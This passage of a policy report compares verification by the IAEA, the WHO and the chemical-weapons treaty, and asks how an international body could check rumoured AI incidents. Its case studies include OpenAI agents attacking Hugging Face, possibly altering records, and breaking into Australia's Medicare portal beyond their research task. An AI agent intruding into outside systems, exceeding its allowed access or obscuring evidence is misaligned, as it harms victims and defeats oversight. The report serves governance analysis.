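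*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Nobody outside Iran has verified what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half, meaning that inspectors could no longer trace the stock from one check to the next. Even if inspectors return and weigh everything they are shown, they may not be able to tell what happened while they were absent.

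Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and said that outsiders must not exploit what inspectors learn. The legal position is fairly clear. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. But Iran's plants came under attack the day after a Board vote, so its fear of handing over up-to-date information about its sites is understandable. An AI body would hold similar material, since its files would describe security weaknesses in the world's most valuable computer systems.

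These three countries are unusually difficult cases. At the end of 2025, only three NPT members without nuclear weapons lacked a safeguards agreement in force, and most inspections never make the news. The IAEA's routine powers work in states that have accepted inspection and want others to trust them. When a state has been determined to refuse, the agency has been good at showing that its declaration was incomplete, but has found out the rest only after a change of policy or government.

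### What the agency can do after an accident

The accident rules were a response to Chernobyl. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention obliges a state to notify the agency of an accident "forthwith", and to notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the agency. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, along with other information it has, including the known or assumed cause. An affected country can ask for more, and the state where the accident happened must reply promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

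The convention requires the agency to pass the information on, but gives it no right to visit the plant, interview the operators, copy their records or rule that an accident took place. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the agency sent a fact-finding team to Japan with the Japanese government's agreement.

The agency's emergency work also depends on governments. During the June 2025 strikes, its Incident and Emergency Centre operated around the clock and monitored the condition of Iran's nuclear plants through constant contact with Iranian officials, according to Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. In the new war of 2026, fighting hampered communications. The centre could still use a regional network of radiation monitors, which had shown no rise above normal levels by March 2, the IAEA (2026) reported. Monitors in neighboring countries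 can therefore provide some of the information a government doesn't, but they detect only radioactive material that crosses the border.

### A radioactive cloud that nobody claimed

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear reactors that is not normally in the air. No government had reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, but they implied a large release somewhere.

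The agency asked European governments for their measurements and whether they knew of an event that could explain them. None reported one on its territory. France's nuclear safety institute used wind patterns to estimate that the most likely origin was between the Volga River and the Ural Mountains. Russia's weather service had recorded a sharp rise in the southern Urals near Mayak, a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that runs Mayak, denied any accident there. A Russian institute then assembled a commission that included foreign scientists, but it did not determine the source. In 2019 a large group of mostly European scientists pooled their countries' measurements and identified Mayak as the likely origin, but Russia still did not accept responsibility.

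This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for a rumored AI incident. Verification went well because dozens of laboratories independent of Russia had measured the same substance, so nobody could seriously deny that the cloud existed. Its origin was established as a strong probability. The root-cause investigation hardly started, because the evidence was inside a plant that outsiders could not enter and the agency had no power to demand access.

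The convention also limits the duty to notify to releases that could be significant for safety in another country. The ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached the rest of Europe, so even a state that knew what had happened could have argued that it had nothing to report. If an AI agreement limited reporting to serious harm abroad, states could use the same argument to avoid reporting near misses.

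A duty to notify also works only if the responsible party knows it caused the incident. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even an honest company in its position would have had nothing to report to an international body.

### Which tools would work on AI?

The most detailed attempt to answer this is Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), which looks for AI versions of 24 of the agency's safeguards tools. Krawec rates the tools by how easy they would be to put into practice, and takes no side on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI".

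A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and leaks gets a high rating. The IAEA already runs one for nuclear matters, which software updates twice a day and analysts correct by hand. An AI version would need no government's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers, including incident reports, gets a medium rating because it depends on companies being willing. Compulsory inventories of data center hardware get a low rating because no existing authority can demand them.

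The ratings are a sensible guide to what to build first, but the easiest tool is among the weakest for investigating an incident. A database of public sources can turn up a rumor, as the OECD's monitor already does, but it cannot confirm one. Before July 16, it would have contained nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, because neither company had said anything.

Much depends on whether AI has anything like the physical evidence that inspectors rely on.

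| Nuclear evidence | Closest AI evidence | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Measured stocks of uranium and plutonium | Inventories of AI chips | Inspectors could count chips, but the count would not show what ran on them |
| Gaps in those stocks after a theft | None for model weights | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place |
| Operating records of a plant | Logs and transcripts | A close match, if companies have to keep them |
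| Seals on containers | Tamper-evident copies of logs | A good match, if someone set them up before the incident |
| Uranium particles on a wall | Traces on the victim's computers | They can show an attack, but may not identify the model |
| Radioactivity in the air of several countries | Similar attacks on victims in several countries | Weak, because no monitoring network routinely compares them |

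Accounting for nuclear material is central to safeguards, but it is the part that applies least to AI. A kilogram of uranium is in one place at a time, while model weights are a file that can be copied. Inspectors could confirm that a company still had its model without learning whether someone else had it too. Chips are physical objects and easier to count. An inventory of them might help enforce a limit on the size of data centers, but it would do little to help an investigator learn why an agent moved money on a particular night.

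AI has no dependable equivalent of the uranium particle either. The particles in Iran survived efforts to clean up, and a laboratory can learn something from their composition about the process that made them. Hugging Face had a detailed record of its intruder's activity and still could not identify the model. A careful attacker can also wipe a victim's logs. Notice periods make sense in the nuclear rules partly because nobody can remove every trace of an enrichment plant in 24 hours. Because someone can delete a transcript in seconds, an AI inspector would need companies to preserve their records from the first alarm.

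Records and seals carry over better to AI. A developer could compute a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with an outside body. Nobody could read the logs from the hash, but after an incident investigators could recompute it and check whether the logs had changed. This would have helped METR, which could not rule out that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it. The hash would not show whether the logs were complete or accurate when the developer created them, just as a seal on a drum does not show what was put inside.

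Several of the agency's working rules need no physical evidence and would suit a developer as well as a state. The agency gives the accused party a chance to explain before drawing a conclusion, examines sensitive documents on the owner's premises, and treats an inability to verify as a finding. Krawec also recommends copying its practice of comparing a state's reports with inspectors' measurements and outside sources. METR had little chance to make such comparisons because nearly all its evidence came from OpenAI. Investigators who could also require records from the victim, the cloud provider and the payment company would be much harder to mislead.

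The nuclear bargain is a less attractive model. Wasil points out that states founded the agency after the atomic bomb had made the danger plain to everyone, whereas experts still disagree about the threat from advanced AI. Wasil also notes that the agency's findings have consequences only if governments act on them. Even with that early consensus, the five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers did not accept the inspections they required of others. Each chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection and which measures to include in its additional protocol. The United States and China are two of the five, so an AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out most of the leading developers.

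## How does the WHO check a rumored outbreak?

The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 parties, require the WHO to look for rumors of outbreaks and ask the government concerned about them. The government must give a first answer within 24 hours, whereas the IAEA could ask governments about the ruthenium cloud that crossed Europe, but they had no deadline to answer. If a government turns down the WHO's offer of help, the WHO can warn other governments. The WHO's powers are much weaker than the IAEA's inspection rights, but a rumor is enough to trigger them, and many AI incidents first come to light as rumors.

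The procedure dates from 2005. Earlier versions of the Regulations covered only a few diseases and relied on governments to report them. In the winter of 2002–03, Chinese authorities said little for months about a new pneumonia, later named SARS, while word of it spread by text message and email. Governments then rewrote the Regulations so that the WHO could act on unofficial information.

### From a rumor to a warning

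WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. Article 5(4) requires the WHO to collect information about health events through its own surveillance. Its software, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, scans news sites and other public sources, and staff pick out the items that may matter. Doctors and the WHO's country offices pass on other rumors. Foreign governments are also a source, because Article 9(2) requires a state that finds an infected traveler or contaminated goods from abroad to inform the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

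The WHO assesses the rumor and, under Article 9(1), must consult the government concerned before acting on it. It must share the information it received, and may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so. This gives little protection to a hospital doctor who reports an outbreak, and an engineer reporting on an AI company would probably want more.

If the event might become an international emergency, Article 10(1) requires the WHO to ask the government to verify it. Article 10(2) requires the government, within 24 hours, to reply to or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has on the event. The government must also provide fuller information for a risk assessment, including laboratory results and case numbers where possible, but Article 10(2) sets no deadline for this.

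Article 1 defines "verification" as information from a government confirming the status of an event on its own territory. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning, because a government can verify an outbreak, or the absence of one, without letting anyone else see a test result.

Article 10(3) then requires the WHO to offer to work with the government to assess the risk. The offer can include experts to support an on-site assessment. If the government does not accept and the danger is serious enough, Article 10(4) says the WHO should share what it knows with other governments. It does this first on a secure website, the Event Information Site, and can also publish a public notice.

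Under Article 11(2), the WHO generally cannot share information that a government has itself reported until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. This restriction does not cover rumors from unofficial sources, so a government that reports early keeps more control over its information than one that waits until the press reports the outbreak.

A government cannot veto an emergency declaration. If the government and the WHO's director-general still disagree after 48 hours, Article 12 sends the question to a committee of outside experts, and the director-general decides after hearing their advice. The recommendations that follow a declaration are not binding.

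Governments amended the Regulations in 2024, after two years of negotiation, but barely changed these steps. The main change was to replace "may" with "should" in Article 10(4), which covers the WHO sharing information after a refusal. This makes it harder for the WHO to justify withholding the information, but "should" is still weaker than "shall", the usual word for a duty.

The WHO has no right to enter a country, a hospital or a laboratory. Under Article 13(3), its teams go where a government has asked for them or accepted an offer. The WHO also has no right to samples or to raw data such as individual patient records, and it cannot punish a government that ignores it. KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* notes that the Regulations are legally binding but have no mechanism to enforce compliance.

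### Tanzania's two rumors

On September 10, 2019, the WHO heard unofficially that a patient with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. A day later it heard that the patient had tested positive and that there was another suspected case in the north, Devex reported. By then, Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people in the neighboring Democratic Republic of Congo, and Tanzania had never had a confirmed case.

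On September 14, Tanzania officially reported that it had no Ebola but declined a second test at a WHO center, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The WHO recommends, but cannot require, that countries without previous Ebola outbreaks send their first 50 negative samples to another laboratory for checking.

Five days later the WHO learned, again unofficially, that one of the first patient's contacts was in the hospital, and it sent a formal request under Article 10. Tanzania replied the same day that it had no Ebola and no "suspected case admitted anywhere," according to a WHO notice that Simpet Group reposted. The reply met the 24-hour deadline for a first response, but Tanzania had still not shared clinical data or the results of its investigations, and the WHO could not tell whether the denial was true.

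On September 21, the WHO stated publicly that Tanzania had withheld the details "despite several requests" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *UN agency*, 2019). Such a rebuke is very rare (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Concerns raised about possible Ebola cases in Tanzania*). Britain and the United States acted on the warning by updating their travel advice. But three days after the statement, the WHO still lacked the information it needed to assess the risk (UN News, *Tanzania urged to provide more information on suspected Ebola case*).

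No Ebola outbreak in Tanzania came to light afterwards, so the denial may well have been correct. The public never learned what had made the patients ill.

The WHO's check of the second rumor went better. On January 10, 2025, sources inside Tanzania told the WHO about six suspected cases of Marburg, a relative of Ebola, in the northwestern region of Kagera. Five of the patients had died. The WHO alerted other governments on January 13 and published a notice the next day, while official laboratory results were still pending (WHO, 2025). By then it knew of nine suspected cases and eight deaths. It advised neighboring countries to prepare and everyone to avoid restricting travel or trade. According to AFP's *Eight dead in suspected Marburg outbreak in Tanzania* (2025), the WHO also said it had offered Tanzania's government its full assistance.

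Tanzania's health ministry responded that all the samples had tested negative. The WHO called for more tests at international reference laboratories, and its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, flew to Tanzania. On January 20, after meeting him, President Samia Suluhu Hassan announced a confirmed case, as SciDev.Net reported in *Tanzania confirms second Marburg outbreak after WHO chief visit* (2025). Laboratories in Kagera and Dar es Salaam had both found the virus, while samples from 25 other suspected patients were negative.

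The WHO's rumor became a confirmed outbreak in ten days, and the warning went out a week before the confirmation. It is hard to know how much the publicity contributed. Tanzania had a new president, who was more open about disease than her predecessor, and a visit from the head of the WHO is an unusual amount of attention for one outbreak. New infections also kept adding evidence, and a government that denies an outbreak has to worry that the next patient will turn up at a hospital across the border.

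The procedure started late, however. The first known patient died on December 16, more than three weeks before the WHO heard about the outbreak. The agency later counted ten confirmed or probable cases. Its first notice listed the source as unknown, but health workers could still trace contacts and isolate patients, and by February 10 all 281 listed contacts had completed 21 days of monitoring.

### The first days of COVID-19

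On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO's open-source software picked up a post about the same cases on ProMED, a network that circulates outbreak reports by email. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on January 1 and again on January 2. They replied on January 3 that there were 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The reply was about a day late, counting from the first request. The WHO informed other governments and published its first notice on January 5.

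The rumor was verified quickly. Within a week of the first notice in Wuhan, every government could know that a cluster of unexplained pneumonia existed. But governments also needed to know what the disease was and whether it spread from person to person, and China controlled nearly all the evidence on both questions.

Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January. The sequence became public on January 11, when a Shanghai team released it through a colleague abroad. On January 14 the WHO publicly repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of transmission between people, though one of its own experts warned the same day that limited transmission was possible. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that the virus did spread between people. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later, and the WHO declared an international emergency on January 30.

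The WHO publicly praised China's openness, although four months earlier it had publicly complained about missing information from Tanzania. Recordings that the Associated Press later obtained showed WHO officials complaining in private that they were not getting enough data from China. They feared they would lose what access they had if they criticized China publicly. METR's researchers had a similar worry about AI companies. The problem is probably worse for a permanent agency, because it will need the same government's help with the next outbreak.

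### The search for the origin

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, asked the director-general to help find the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. The WHO first had to agree on terms with China, and an international team did not reach Wuhan until January 14, 2021. It spent four weeks in the country, two of them in quarantine. The joint study had 17 international experts and 17 Chinese ones. Chinese scientists had done most of the underlying work before the visitors arrived.

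The team asked for individual records on the 174 earliest known patients. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the team, said it received only a summary. Raw records might have let the team look for earlier cases or patterns the Chinese analysis had missed. The March 2021 report rated spread from bats to people through another animal as "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident as "extremely unlikely". On the day it came out, Tedros said the team had had difficulty getting raw data and that the laboratory question needed further investigation.

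The head of the WHO was unusually blunt in criticizing a report on the origins of COVID-19 that carried the agency's name. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of the study, which would include audits of laboratories in the Wuhan area. China rejected the plan, and no second phase took place there.

The WHO then set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 members from different countries and no power to collect evidence. In early 2023, the panel saw some of the evidence it had lacked. Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from Wuhan's Huanan market to an international database, where foreign scientists noticed the files. The data came from samples that were about three years old. They showed genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at stalls that also had traces of the virus.

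WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* called the data further evidence that susceptible animals had been at the market, but not proof that they had infected anyone. Outside scientists had found something useful in the files within weeks. By then nobody could test the animals, because the authorities had closed the market on January 1, 2020, and cleaned it.

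The panel delivered its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (SAGO, 2025) on June 27, 2025, after more than three years of work. It found that most of the available scientific evidence supported an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. WHO (2025) announced that all hypotheses remained open and repeated the panel's complaint that much of the necessary information "has not been provided."

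Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) quotes a list of what the WHO still wanted from China, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Health Policy Watch reported that the panel also had no access to key American and German intelligence reports, so it could not test the claims of officials who favored the laboratory theory.

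The members disagreed among themselves. One resigned and three asked the WHO to remove their names from the report, according to Global News. The other 23 later wrote in *COVID's origins*, a *Nature* article, that no one could be certain when, where and how the virus entered the human population until governments met the requests or more data became available.

China's National Health Commission replied that the WHO panel's report contained no new evidence and nothing that contradicted the 2021 joint study. It blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The report did contain little new evidence, because China had not supplied the records the panel had requested.

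The WHO has publicly named the missing records for more than five years, with the support of many governments, but China has not handed them over. Publicity worked far better in Kagera, where Tanzania could end the criticism by announcing one positive test and accepting help. To do the same, China would have to release records that might implicate a state laboratory or a badly regulated animal trade in a pandemic that killed millions of people. Outsiders cannot tell whether the records would instead clear China, in which case withholding them has been a damaging mistake. The WHO also lacks the IAEA's power to report such a refusal to the Security Council.

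### What the reformers asked for and what they got

In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Assembly had requested, proposed stronger powers for the WHO. The panel was led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. Under its proposal, the WHO could publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and investigate in any country at short notice. Investigators would have access to the relevant sites and samples, and would hold standing visas so that they did not have to wait for an embassy.

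States took up the proposals in two negotiations. One amended the Regulations, and the other produced the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, which the World Health Assembly adopted on May 20, 2025.

| The panel's proposal | Regulations as amended in 2024 | Pandemic Agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish outbreak information at once, without approval | The WHO must still consult the government first; it "should" inform other states if the government declines its help | No new power |
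| Visit relevant sites at short notice, with standing visas | Visits only with the government's consent | No right to visit |
| Obtain samples | No duty to provide them | A system for sharing pathogens, in an unfinished annex |

In 2022 the United States proposed stronger wording, which negotiators did not adopt. A government's failure to accept the WHO's help within 48 hours would have counted as a refusal, and the WHO would then have had to share its information with other states immediately if the risk justified it. This would have fixed a weakness, since a government can delay a warning by neither accepting nor refusing the offer.

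The United States then formally rejected even the weaker text. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced the decision on July 18, 2025, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that the changes threatened American sovereignty and civil liberties. According to Health Policy Watch, Tedros answered that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that American negotiators had actively helped draft the amendments. The text supports Tedros on the WHO's powers, since it calls the agency's recommendations "non-binding advice" and gives the agency no right to enter a country. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

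The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 presentation by Shideed and Barragán Montes, listed them as in force for 184 of the 197 parties. The exceptions included Argentina, Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Some of these governments had no deep objection. Austria, for example, rejected the amendments because its parliament needed more time. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had until March 2026 to opt out because they had rejected an earlier set of changes. The amendments were due to apply that September to any of the four that did not opt out.

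The amendments also created a committee of states to oversee how countries carry out the Regulations. It first met from August 31 to September 2, 2026. Its draft terms of reference described an approach based on collaboration and "peer-learning". *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026) criticizes this approach for weakening states' control over the process. Countries may well learn from each other through the committee, but it poses little threat to a government that hides an outbreak.

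No state voted against the Pandemic Agreement in committee, though 11 abstained and the United States took no part. The agreement is not yet open for signature. States still have to finish its annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly and receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Many poorer countries want that exchange guaranteed because they have supplied samples in the past and then waited for the vaccines.

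Progress on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex has been slow. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, became the new leader of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After that month's round, states again promised to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Even if completed, the annex would cover pathogens and their genetic sequences but would not oblige a state to open a laboratory's safety records.

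Governments refused to accept inspections even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, which was about as strong a reason to accept them as they are likely to get. Short-notice inspections of AI companies would probably meet at least as much resistance. An arrangement like the exchange of samples for vaccines might reduce it. A country might be more willing to share evidence about an attack by AI agents if it received security fixes and technical help in return.

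### What an AI body could copy

The most useful WHO practice to copy is asking governments about rumors. With a rule like Article 10, an AI incident body could take a newspaper story from the OECD's monitor, ask the government or company concerned about it and expect a reply. It would also need a duty like the one in Article 9(2), because the victim may see the evidence first, as Hugging Face did.

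If the body received no adequate answer, it could tell other governments. Security staff elsewhere could then look for the same pattern in their own logs, change exposed passwords or disconnect a vulnerable service without knowing why an agent misbehaved. Hugging Face's public notice gave others the chance to take such steps before anyone had identified the attacker.

The WHO's practice of alerting governments before the public would suit AI attacks, because an early public notice might describe a weakness that other attackers could use. A few days of confidential warning would give companies time to fix it. An international body would also have to guard against false rumors, since an unfounded accusation can drive away a company's customers. The WHO does this by asking the government first and calling a case "suspected" until a laboratory confirms it.

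The definition of a non-answer matters because Tanzania's reply of September 19, 2019, would have satisfied a rule that punished only silence. An AI company could likewise satisfy such a rule by replying within the hour that it had found no evidence of an incident. The WHO's statement was effective because it listed the missing information, including clinical data and test results. For an AI incident, the list might include the relevant logs, the model version and the dates the company had searched.

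Publicity is much less likely to reveal the cause. A continuing outbreak will produce new patients and new samples, some of them in other countries, so a false denial may not last long. But an AI agent can finish its work in one night and leave the only full transcript with its developer. If the developer says it found nothing, there may never be a second case to prove it wrong. A company facing lawsuits might also prefer years of criticism to disclosure, as China apparently did with its early records.

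## What could a request for clarification settle about an AI incident?

A request for clarification is the easiest power for an international body to use, because it needs only a letter and a deadline. The WHO's 24-hour rule for outbreaks and the treaty banning chemical weapons both provide versions of it. A body for AI would have to decide which reports to ask about and how far to believe the replies.

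### Which reports merit a request?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Applying them in order gives one of three results: "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (countries should share information or offer help) or "discard".

| Criterion | What meets it | What someone would have to know |
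|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | An AI system was a causal factor | Whether records link the event to an AI system |
| 2. Scope | The incident is outside excluded fields, such as military use | Who was using the system, and for what |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control | What the developer's logs show; no proof of harm needed |
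| 4. Pattern | A root cause shared with other recent incidents | The causes of several incidents, perhaps at different companies |
| 5. Harm | Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale | The victims' losses |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Containment needs several countries | Where the system and its victims are |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Permanent damage in one country affects others | Whether anyone can restore the systems and data |
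| 8. Near miss | A narrow escape exposes a weakness that others share | How the failure happened, and who else is exposed |

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it meets criterion 3 or combines severe harm with cross-border spread. A near miss usually produces an alert. When Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, they classified five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI. They classified two as "alert" and three as "discard".

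Criterion 3 is the best idea in the scheme. A developer that notices the theft of its model weights usually cannot see what the thief does with them, so a rule that requires proof of harm will trigger reports too late. Gomez and colleagues criticize California's AI safety law, SB 53, for counting the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The WHO's regulations, by contrast, require notification of even a single smallpox case.

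The criteria are harder to apply early. On July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, it believed the intruder was an autonomous AI system, which was enough for criterion 1. It did not know who had sent the agents, so it could not have ruled out a military operation under criterion 2. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that a developer had lost control of its agents, and OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to them. Criterion 4 depends on the root cause, which was still in dispute in late August. On the facts known then, the attack might have justified an alert as a near miss. Five days later, after OpenAI accepted responsibility, the same event would have been rated "escalate" immediately.

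Gomez and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, finding that triggers work only if the underlying definitions are clear and somebody holds the necessary data. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some government influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

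The criteria would work better for requests if the body assumed the report was accurate when applying them. American courts similarly assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true when deciding whether a lawsuit may proceed. If the report would justify an alert if accurate, and has some basis, such as a victim's log or a named witness, the body should send a letter requesting clarification. It could then apply the criteria again to the reply. For criterion 4, it would have to accept signs of a common source, because it could not yet know the causes. A mistaken request, sent in confidence, would take up some of the recipient's staff time.

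Thresholds that a victim can measure also help. The European Union's rules for computer failures in finance, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model, use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A bank can often measure these on the first day.

A request for clarification suits an event with a specific date better than harm that builds up across millions of conversations. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in such rates. An international body could ask for the figures every few months, but that would be routine monitoring rather than a request about an incident, and developers would need to define and measure these rates in the same way.

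### Ten days in one treaty, no deadline in the other

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, sets out the more developed procedure in Article IX. A member that doubts another's compliance can write to that state directly. The other state must reply within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so.

The questioner can also go through the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states. The treaty organization's director-general then forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused state has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours. If the reply is inadequate, the questioner can ask the Council to obtain more information. The Council can have a group of experts examine the available information and report on the facts. A state that is still dissatisfied can call for a special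 session of the Council and, after 60 days, a special session of the full membership. A state can request a challenge inspection without first taking any of these steps.

The older Biological Weapons Convention has almost none of this. In Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, but the article sets no deadline and does not describe an adequate answer. Members later agreed that any of them could call a consultative meeting.

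Cuba was the first to use that procedure, in 1997. It alleged that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island the previous October. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to signal the plane's position to a Cuban airliner. The members met in August, ten months after the flight. In December the chairman reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the time that had passed.

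But a deadline does not guarantee a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 countries used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded within days, largely with questions of its own, and the 45 complained that it had not answered theirs. The chemical treaty at least gave them grounds to complain, because it required Russia to provide an explanation as well as a reply.

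An AI body should copy that standard but change two other things. Ten days is too long to wait for a first reply while agents are still inside someone's network, so the body would need a deadline closer to the WHO's for the basic facts, with the longer period for a full answer. It would also need to let more parties ask, since Article IX gives that right only to states. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so under such a rule some other government would have had to take up Hugging Face's case with the US government. Victims should be able to bring evidence to the body, and the body should be able to request clarification on its own initiative. Unless host states pass laws obliging developers to reply, its requests would go to a government that may know less than the company does.

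### The Medicare breach, question by question

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.

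Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI partly explained its disclosure habits that same month, after the takeover of the German wiki became public. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Confirms Wiki Incident, Promises New Disclosure Framework* (2026), the company said it had treated cases of misbehaving agents largely as a matter for research publications and that this had to change. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech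 at the UN and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

An international body could not have asked about Medicare in June, because there was no rumor to ask about. It could have written to OpenAI on July 21, when the company accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and asked which other outside systems its agents had entered. On a 10-day deadline, OpenAI would have replied by July 31, quite possibly before it had found the Medicare breach, so an honest reply could have left the breach out. If OpenAI also had a duty to correct earlier answers, Australia could still have heard about the breach in mid-August, about four weeks sooner than it did.

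By September the body could have asked much more specific questions. The last column of the table shows whether Services Australia's own records could confirm each answer, assuming the agency still had its server logs from June.

| Question | Who could answer | Could the victim's records confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent enter the portal, and from which internet addresses? | OpenAI | Yes |
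| Which files did it read, list or create? | OpenAI, from the transcript | Partly; logs may show requests without showing what the server sent back |
| Could it have reached patient records or passwords? | Services Australia | Yes, by checking what the server held |
| Which model was it, with what instructions and safeguards? | OpenAI | No |
| When did OpenAI find the breach, and why did it wait to report it? | OpenAI | No, apart from the time the email arrived |
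| Which other Australian systems did its agents try to enter? | OpenAI | No; each agency would have to check its own logs |
| Where are the files it took, and who has seen them? | OpenAI | No |
| Has anyone else used the same weakness? | Services Australia | Partly, as far back as the logs go |

The agency could check only the answers about its own server. Those answers are worth having because Australians would learn from them whether their medical records were at risk. The agency confirmed in five days that the portal had a weakness, but confirming that an OpenAI agent used that weakness on June 19 would require matching the portal's logs with the agent's transcript.

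OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". It also said the agent had read internal program files and settings. This fits the government's later statement that the agent reached both public and non-public files, reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). A follow-up letter should still ask which records OpenAI searched and how. OpenAI had offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, which suggests it would have answered.

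Establishing whether the list was complete is much harder. Hollingworth reported that, by September 24, three other Australian government systems were also potentially compromised. An accurate answer about the Medicare portal would have revealed nothing about those systems.

The Australian side of the delay is easier to fix. A warning about a breach of a national health service sat in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The WHO's regulations require every government to keep a contact office that the agency can reach at all hours, and an AI agreement could require the same of governments and large developers.

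### The scans of a UN website

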